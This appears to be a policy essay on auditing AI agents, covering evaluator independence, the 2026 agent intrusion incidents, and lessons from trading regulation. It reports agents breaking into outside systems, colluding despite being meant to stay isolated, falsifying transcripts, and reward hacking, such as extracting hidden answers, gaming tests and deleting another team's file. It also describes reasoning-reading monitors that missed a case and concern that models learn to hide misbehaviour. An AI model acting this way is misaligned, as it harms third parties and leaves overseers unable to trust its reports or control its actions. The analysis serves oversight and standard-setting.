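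The example organisation could create the same difficulty with a much simpler verdict. Suppose an auditor reports that breaches are rarer than 1 in 10,000, but the organisation redacts the number of checks. After 30,000 clean checks, the claim would hold at 95 per cent confidence. After 300, the auditor could rule out only rates above 1 in 100, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean 4,800 breaches a day. Unless the number of checks is published, readers can't tell whether it supports the claim and have to trust the auditor.

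Trust in the evaluator matters even more when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different verdict from the same material, as the legally trained assessors sometimes did, but nobody can check this while only one team can see the evidence.

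Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Independent scientists, who gain much less than company employees from rapid development, could help set standards. Competing developers could copy safety methods that work. Cotra, who helped carry out METR's investigation at OpenAI, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

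Cotra also doubts that verification should come first. Developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, so an audit of them would establish very little. Cotra argues that outside researchers should first produce evidence about what agents do and which controls work, and that shared standards can then build on that evidence. The argument is a good one when the risk is losing control of AI systems, which nobody knows how to measure well. It applies less to a rule such as the example organisation's, because an assessor can already check whether a particular file went to an unauthorised address.

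Where publication really would be dangerous, a second evaluator could examine the same confidential material and publish a separate verdict, so the public would learn whether competent people agreed. Judging by METR's assessment, this would take about another half a year of one person's work. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

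### What the 2026 incidents left on record

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the larger incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth in September.

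| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | Attack began on 11 July 2026 | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
| When the developer found the incident | METR did not investigate this | 24 July | August |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July | September |

Anthropic had had the evidence of its first three incidents since April. It started looking because OpenAI had just published an incident of its own, and it found all three within a day. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff found the fourth in a set that the original search had missed. Another company's public report and the preparations for an outside review therefore led Anthropic to find incidents that its routine checks had missed.

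Anthropic began notifying the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the end of the month had not noticed the incidents. In the fourth case, at least six months passed before the agent's actions were discovered. A developer that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum might never have discovered them.

After this, Anthropic widened its search to the 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. But Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, and its report does not estimate how many incidents such a search would miss. METR has since agreed to investigate, with at least eight weeks' access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of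 the incidents, which should also allow it to test the search.

In investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But some communication was missing from the records, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. These problems are a reason to keep audit records in separate, tamper-evident storage.

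METR's investigators also had too much to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The example organisation's twenty reviewers faced the same shortage of attention.

OpenAI decided what METR's investigation covered, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not how promptly OpenAI's staff responded, which matters at least as much for judging the company's oversight. Other evidence suggests the response was slow at first, since engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance.

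METR's private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The company did respond well to criticism. METR was originally due to spend two days on site, and when it pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more transcripts. Six days in total is still very little for an incident of this size. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

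A complete record can also mislead the people interpreting it. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and their reasoning suggested they believed it. By September, the company had tested this explanation by altering the evidence in the transcripts and rerunning the models. It concluded that the models had disregarded signs that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

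Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public and for releasing the transcript of the most worrying case for others to examine. But for about six weeks, its first interpretation was the only detailed one the public had. Some of its software was prone to the same mistake. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

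### Which rules applied to the tests

The instructions were a poor standard for judging the agents' actions. Anthropic told the agents in their prompts that they had no internet access, which was false, and did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. An assessor who saw only the prompt could argue that an agent had broken no instruction, even though it had entered the systems of a company that never agreed to take part.

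People disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release. The argument for applying that exemption here is that developers ran the tests to find out what their models could do before releasing them, and that they might run fewer if every such test brought legal duties.

The opposing argument relies on the exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act describes this as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and the agents were outside both when they entered other companies' systems. A developer could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

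Whether the exemption applies could also depend on when a model was released. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pre-release evaluation METR had summarised on 26 June, and others ran on an internal model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in July, the exemption might cover only some of the agents, even though they attacked the same company together.

If the exemption applies, the law does not cover the settings where developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Lawmakers could close this gap without regulating all research, for example by requiring developers to report any test that affects someone else's system. The Act's existing reporting duties would be a poor substitute. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the exemption would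 probably exclude tests of unreleased models from that duty too. The separate duty for high-risk systems does not apply in practice until late 2027 at the earliest.

Government testers can have similar incidents. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model's internet access was intentional. A reporting rule based on effects would cover this incident too, regardless of who ran the test or whether they had planned for the agent to be online.

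### Independence and payment

An auditor who depends on a company for income or access has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and is funded by donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. But it does accept free use of the companies' models, which was worth roughly $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation.

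In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that some such relationships would count as conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors, for example having lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

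The criticism about authority is correct. The claim that METR isn't meaningfully independent is harder to defend after November, when METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. Gyges, writing in September, couldn't have known this, but METR had already faulted the February report in May. Still, an evaluator that is frank about large matters can accommodate a developer on small ones, and METR's own account of the unflattering claims it left out suggests this sometimes happens.

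Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an embedded team will always depend on the company operationally to some degree, because it needs the company's computers and badges. Goodfire's findings from its work at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent assessment.

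Donations may not be enough to pay for regular audits of a whole industry. If the companies pay instead, each will be tempted to choose an auditor known for leniency. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

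There is good evidence from another field that who pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some factories. These factories' auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories reduced their pollution.

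AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations have the necessary skills. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, because a model's behaviour varies and the developer controls access to it. But the fixed fee and the central fund would work in much the same way.

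### Voluntary access and legal powers

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, an AI developer that disagrees with its evaluators can end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it. Evaluators know that their access depends on developers' consent. METR says it knew its report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

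Outside evaluators may have access to a company's systems but no power to act on what they find. If METR discovers that a monitor doesn't work, it can tell the company and, within the terms of its agreement, the public, but it can't order the company to stop using the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could strengthen these evaluations by publicly committing in advance to pause a model's use when evaluators report certain failures, so that ignoring the findings would mean breaking a public promise.

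Voluntary access does have advantages. METR's team was inside OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the attack, while an official inquiry might have spent that time settling who had jurisdiction. Companies may also share more with people they trust not to punish them. Public authorities often lack the technical staff for this work, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision.

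Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from the work. A similar body for AI would approve auditing standards, check the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. This would address leniency among auditors, but a developer could still refuse to be audited unless a law or a large customer required it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of purchase, which could take effect sooner than a general law.

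Legal powers matter most when a company doesn't want to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can inspect premises and demand documents without the company's agreement. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a way for legislators to see METR's full report. A subpoena could give them the redacted evidence without making it public. But they would need experts to interpret it, and the more people read it, the harder it is to keep confidential.

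Voluntary evaluation and legal requirements can support each other. Voluntary evaluators can work out which records and tests are informative, as METR is doing now, and a law can then require those from every developer, including those that never invited outside evaluators. A law passed before that work is done may require documents that reveal little, but without any law, the developers with the most to hide will be the easiest to overlook.

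### What to publish

The public needs enough information to judge the assessment as well as the company. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for every audit report, covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. METR's experience suggests also including who set the scope, who paid, whether the company could withdraw, and whether the conclusions depend on redacted evidence, none of which reveals a trade secret.

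A useful notice from the example organisation might read: "An auditor we did not choose checked 30,000 of our agents' actions in October and found no breaches of data rule 3. We redacted the names of customers and suppliers. The auditor did not examine our suppliers' agents." A customer would learn from the last sentence that the audit did not cover the translation service.

Redactions could also expire. Information that would help a competitor this month may be useless to it in two years, but would still help the public judge whether the original verdict was sound. A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report when it releases the redacted one, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had changed the text. Some material, such as weaknesses in monitors still in use, would have to stay secret for longer.

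Publication can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to avoid exposing the organisations its agents had entered. Those organisations needed to hear sooner than the public, and they needed different information: which of their systems an agent had reached, what it had taken and which passwords to change. When Anthropic told the public on 30 July, it was still trying to contact one of the organisations.

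## What can be learned from the rules for automated trading?

Computers were trading securities faster than anyone could watch long before AI agents existed. Market regulators can also demand records from every firm involved, which METR can't do at an AI company. Even so, both regulators and firms were unprepared for two failures, in 2010 and 2012.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its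 program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using several methods that took account of price and time.

The 9 per cent target didn't limit the program's selling, because the amount it allowed rose with trading volume. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, traded nearly 140,000 contracts but reduced their combined holdings by only about 2,000. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. An organisation could make the same mistake with AI agents by letting each agent send one message for every message it receives. Two agents replying to each other would never reach that limit, whereas a fixed number of messages per hour would stop them.

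At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices steadied when it resumed. But many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had automatic pauses of their own, and so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000.

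The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but chose the 60 per cent cut-off only after the market had closed. Someone who sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price had to accept the loss. Many traders complained that the process wasn't transparent, and in September the SEC approved more objective criteria. A cut-off chosen after the event would also fail Fuller's requirement that rules be prospective.

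The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012) reports that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said dozens of specialists had needed four months to gather and process the data for a few hours of trading. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the futures market on the day of the crash by placing large orders and cancelling them. The 2010 report had not identified this conduct, and people still disagree about how much it contributed to the crash.

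### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). A defect prevented the program from registering filled orders, so it kept sending more. The firm lost over $460 million.

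Staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned the program and identified an error, as Advisor.ca reports. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, orders kept going out while engineers looked for the fault. Knight had a tool for monitoring risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm hadn't linked it to order entry. Exceeding the firm's capital limit therefore didn't stop the orders.

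Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* lists other controls the SEC found inadequate, namely Knight's procedures for testing and installing new code and its written guidance for staff on responding to a serious incident. The SEC (2013) also found that Knight had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost. The risk of similar losses therefore gave other trading firms a much stronger reason to fix their controls than the fear of a fine. Organisations whose agents leak personal data don't have the same incentive, because their customers bear much of the harm.

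### Limits before an order is sent

Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and which took effect in 2011. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the rule requires brokers with market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access, including controls on erroneous or duplicate orders and on orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. These checks run before an order reaches an exchange.

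The rule lets each firm choose its own dollar limit, so two firms could comply with very different limits. Like the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight, it leaves assessors to judge what is reasonable. But once a firm has set a limit, anyone with access to its systems can test whether the software enforces it. An assessor could have found the missing link at Knight by sending one simulated order above the limit.

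Such limits work better against disasters than against small breaches. In the earlier sampling example, the organisation's agents take about 1,000 outgoing actions an hour. If each action normally contains one customer's details, the gateway could block anything beyond 2,000 customer records an hour. That limit would stop an agent from emailing the whole database of 200,000 customers, but it wouldn't stop the day's 40 outgoing breaches if each involved only one customer.

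### Do trading pauses work?

In June 2010, the SEC approved circuit breakers for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes across all US markets. This still allowed extreme trades before the pause began. A later mechanism, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a price band around the recent price. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band as first approved was 5 per cent for shares in the main indices and 10 per cent for most others, and doubled around the opening and close. A $40 share with a 5 per cent band could trade only between $38 and $42. Trading pauses if the price gets stuck at the edge of the band.

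The best-known evidence for pauses comes from a five-second pause in futures trading during the Flash Crash. Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified to Congress that the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. CME Group (2010) then urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. The company had an interest in praising its own software, but the SEC and CFTC also concluded that the pause gave traders time to reassess and let buyers return. Still, this was a single event, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pause.

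Later experience with automatic trading halts is mixed. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent morning in the US markets, the limit up-limit down rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Critics argued that so many pauses made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The breakers closed the market on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended them. One explanation is that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts. The two thresholds were also so close together that prices had little room to settle after the first halt.

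A pause therefore seems most useful when it is brief, covers everything closely connected and isn't triggered by fairly ordinary movements. Wide coverage matters for AI agents too. If a supplier's agent stops after a suspected leak, the example organisation's agents might send the same complaint to a second supplier, giving the customer's name to another company. Stopping the whole task would avoid this, but each company can usually stop only its own agents. The companies also lack a signal like a share price, which shows every trader within seconds that something may be wrong.

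### How accurate clocks have to be

Investigators can't reconstruct fast trading if firms' clocks disagree. An EU technical standard, RTS 25, which applied from January 2018, required the clocks of high-frequency traders to stay within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time, the international reference, but allowed one second for orders agreed by voice. The SEC proposed a similar distinction in November 2026, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Most business clocks would have to be accurate to 50 milliseconds, but those used only for manual orders and for allocation reports could be off by a second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opened and during the day, and keep the results for at least three years.

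In both cases, the permitted clock error depends on how fast the participants act. Rules for AI agents could follow the same principle. In the earlier example, each step took about a second as the complaint passed between three companies. If each clock could be off by a second in either direction, two clocks could differ by two seconds, and the log times could put the steps in the wrong order. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the clocks would differ by at most a tenth of a second, and the order would be right. Logical counters could also establish the order, but only if all three companies used them. A clock rule is easier to adopt because companies don't have to agree on what counts as an action.

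### One record for the whole market

Twenty days after the Flash Crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across all US exchanges. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), exchanges and brokers that create, route, change, cancel or execute an order must report the action by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Each report includes a code for the firm, and the central system links all the reports about an order, even when it passes through several firms.

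This closely resembles the record an auditor would want of a complaint that passes between three companies' agents. Building it took 14 years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the trail. |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule by three votes to two and gives the exchanges 270 days to submit a plan. |
| September 2014 | The exchanges submit their first plan. |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves a revised plan. |
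| January 2017 | The exchanges choose Thesys Technologies to build and run the system. |
| February 2019 | They replace Thesys with FINRA, which regulates brokers on the industry's behalf. |
| July 2024 | The exchanges report that the trail is complete. |

The consolidated audit trail also cost more than expected. In 2016, the SEC estimated the costs at about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges initially approved a budget of $248 million for 2025, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* (2025) reports that they had spent over $500 million building the system by then. One reason was that the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the 14.6 trillion records a year anticipated in the plan.

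The cost per event is tiny, however. Dividing the 2025 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, recording the example organisation's 480,000 daily actions would cost less than a dollar a day. This is a rough guide because a message with an attached file takes up far more space than a share order, and a small system would spread its fixed costs over fewer events. But it suggests the number of actions alone wouldn't make a shared record unaffordable.

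Who should pay for the trail has been harder to settle. A federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC approved an interim replacement in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in court within days. That month the SEC also cut the trail's costs by letting the exchanges delete data older than three years and process reports more slowly, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

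The trail's original design included investors' names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, an industry group that led the opposition, called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and argued that collecting personal details violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC relaxed the requirements in 2020 and 2025 and removed the remaining customer and account details in January 2026. The trail now identifies each customer only by a code, and regulators who need a name must request it from the broker.

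Removing names would be less effective for agents' records than for trading records. An investigator can often recognise a manipulative pattern of orders from the codes, prices and times alone, but proving that an agent leaked information usually requires the message itself.

The future of the Consolidated Audit Trail is uncertain again. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613, take over the trail from 29 exchanges and associations, run it with money from Congress, and cut more than $100 million from its annual costs (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Firms would continue to report much the same data. The American Securities Association welcomed the plan, as did SIFMA, another industry group (Traders Magazine, 2026, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*). The public can comment until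 25 January 2027. One lesson for AI standards is to decide who will run and pay for a shared record before building it.

### How far the comparison holds

When regulators built the trail, they had advantages they wouldn't have with AI agents. Every order specifies a security, a quantity, and whether to buy or sell. Agents' actions have no such common unit. One company may log the handling of a complaint as a single action, while another logs ten separate calls to other systems. If the example organisation grouped its calls in tens and each breach fell into a different group, its breach rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although the agents had done the same things. A competitor could make its rate look better by splitting actions into smaller steps.

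Securities law also controls who can take part. Brokers have to register, exchanges are few enough to list, and the SEC can demand records from all of them. But almost anyone can start an agent and connect it to email or the web. The translation service that stored the customer's name may be in another country and have no duty to report to anyone. A single record of everything agents do would therefore be much harder to create than the Consolidated Audit Trail.

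Mistakes are also easier to recognise and undo in markets. A trade at one cent in a share that was worth $40 a minute earlier is obviously wrong, and the exchange can cancel it. A leak of personal data is seldom as obvious, and nobody can undo it.

The lesson from Knight still applies despite these differences, because an organisation can act on it without a regulator or a common unit. The system monitoring the agents should be able to stop them automatically when they reach a fixed limit, and a named person must respond to warnings. A regulator could also turn the automatic stop into a common test by having each organisation attempt a harmless action above its limit and publish how long its agents took to stop.

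Pauses and shared records need a central point that many agents' actions pass through. Providers of widely used models could serve as one, since they can cut off many customers' agents at once if a fault appears in the model. But they see the requests sent to the model and may not see what happens afterwards.

A shared record is most realistic for actions that already resemble share orders. Payments are a good candidate because each has an amount, a payer and a recipient, and usually passes through a licensed institution. Banks everywhere could use the same codes to record which agent started a payment and on whose authority. An investigator could then trace an agent's payments from one company to another without first negotiating with each company for its logs.

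## How should a standard be written and revised so that everyone is measured alike?

Two banks could record their agents' payments in the same format and still report different error rates if one counts payments and the other counts customers. A shared record provides a common benchmark only when a standard specifies what to count and how. Standards also change, and a careless revision can make this year's figures impossible to compare with last year's.

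### What each kind of standard can establish

Some standards cover how an organisation is managed, some cover the technical features of a system, and some set limits on measured outcomes. They give an assessor very different evidence about an action that nobody watched:

| Kind of standard | Possible requirement | What compliance reveals about an unwatched action |
|---|---|---|
| Management process | A named manager reviews agent incidents every month | Someone is responsible if a breach comes to light |
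| Technical feature | A gateway logs every outgoing message and can block it | A record should exist, and a control could have stopped the action |
| Measured outcome | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 outgoing messages breach the data rule | How likely the action was to be a breach, within a stated error |

The example organisation could fully meet the first two requirements and still commit 48 breaches a day, because only a limit on outcomes applies directly to what its agents do at night.

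Outcome standards leave organisations free to choose how to comply, but they can be hard to audit and easy to game (Schiff, 2026, *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*). Process standards are easier to verify but can turn into box-ticking. Existing documents on AI performance, such as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on robustness testing, often do not set numerical limits.

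An outcome standard also depends on the other two kinds, because nobody can measure breaches without a log, and a log deteriorates unless someone has the job of maintaining it. A standard for agents therefore needs all three, but its public verdict should be about outcomes.

### Making "effective human oversight" checkable

Assessors would have much less to disagree about if the AI Act's requirement of "effective" oversight specified what to count, over what period and with what margin of error. It might look like this:

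| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population of actions | Every transfer of data out of the organisation by its agents, including short-lived copies of agents |
| Unit | One customer's data reaching one recipient |
| Breach | A transfer of personal data that no contract or consent on a published list authorises. Details sent to the same recipient within 30 days count together |
| Time window | One calendar quarter. Oversight must stop a breach before the data leaves |
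| Result and error bound | Oversight stops at least 80 per cent of breaches, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Assessment method | An outside assessor plants 100 breaches at random times, using invented customers. Oversight must stop at least 87 |
| Changes that trigger reassessment | A new model, tool, automated reviewer or source of data, or a cut of more than a fifth in reviewing staff |

The pass mark is 87 because oversight that really stopped only 80 per cent of breaches would reach it less than 5 per cent of the time. Under the 30-day rule, the overnight queries from the earlier example count as one breach.

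Twenty reviewers who read 2 per cent of the log the next morning would stop none of the planted breaches. An automated reviewer that blocked 89 per cent of them would pass the test about four times in five. To reduce the role of luck, the assessor could plant 400 breaches and set the pass mark at 334. The same automated reviewer would then almost always pass.

Software that blocks messages is arguably not human oversight, and Article 14 expects people to be able to halt a system. A separate drill could test whether they can. For example, the assessor could make an agent misbehave without warning the staff and time how long they take to stop it.

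More seriously, the requirement measures the share of breaches stopped, not how many the agents attempt. If one organisation's agents attempt 40 breaches a day and another's attempt one, both could pass by stopping 80 per cent, but the first would let through eight a day and the second would let through one every five days. The standard should therefore also limit the number of breaches that get through.

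Whether 80 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. Statistics can't settle that, so a public body should choose the figure and explain the choice. The assessor should publish the kinds of breach the test covers but keep the individual cases secret.

### Units and denominators

Suppose two companies each run 10,000 tasks of 100 actions, and each commits ten breaches, each in a different task. One company divides by tasks and reports a breach rate of 0.1 per cent. The other divides by actions and reports 0.001 per cent, a hundred times lower for identical conduct. If the standard allowed 1 breach in 10,000 without specifying tasks or actions, the first company would fail and the second would pass.

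The numerator needs a definition too. If all ten breaches happened in a single task, a company could report that only 0.01 per cent of its tasks contained a breach.

A company can also improve its rate by adding harmless actions. If the example organisation had its agents check their own status an extra 480,000 times a day, its breach rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 while the same 48 breaches continued. Dividing by the actions that could have leaked data makes this harder. The same conduct looks quite different depending on the denominator:

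| Way of reporting | Result for the example organisation |
|---|---|
| Breaches per action | 1 in 10,000 |
| Outgoing breaches per outgoing action | 1 in 600 |
| Breaches per day | 48 |
| Breaches per customer per year | about 1 for every 11 customers |

The last row assumes that there are 200,000 customers and that each breach affects one customer. Customers would probably find this figure the most useful, but the rate per outgoing action is better for comparing two organisations' controls. If organisations published the counts behind each rate, anyone could recalculate the others.

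Sometimes nobody knows how many actions AI agents took, so a count of failures can't be converted into a failure rate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which its AI classifier rated 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, and the site has no count of total agent actions. They show what kinds of failure users encounter, but a product with a million users will attract more complaints than one with a thousand even if it is safer.

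### When a measure becomes a target

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the problem applies to any measure that stands in for a goal. People under pressure to improve the measure will find ways that do nothing for the goal. If the example organisation paid its engineers a bonus for recording fewer breaches, they could earn it by fixing the agents or by loosening the definition of personal data.

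AI agents can exploit a measure without anyone at the company intending it. In reward hacking, an agent passes a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose, for example by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. METR (2026) found that reward hacking made its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol very unstable.

METR was estimating the model's 50 per cent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that an agent completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software,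 and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring cheating measures something different. Counting it as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

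A standard should define cheating and specify how to score results affected by it before anyone sees those results. Otherwise, an organisation could pick the scoring method that gives the verdict it wants. If another method would change the verdict, the standard should require assessors to publish the results under that method too. NIST has also called on evaluators to standardise how they find and prevent cheating on agent benchmarks.

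Cheating is difficult to detect because evaluators usually rely on people or AI models to recognise it, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes building loopholes into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This settles whether an agent used a planted loophole, but an agent that found a different one could still escape notice.

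Cheating rates can fall because models behave better or because they hide their cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A developer that trains a model until its monitor stops raising alarms can't treat the lack of alarms as evidence of good behaviour. It needs a separate test that wasn't used in training.

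### What a public comparison shows

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how models behave on safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking in 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

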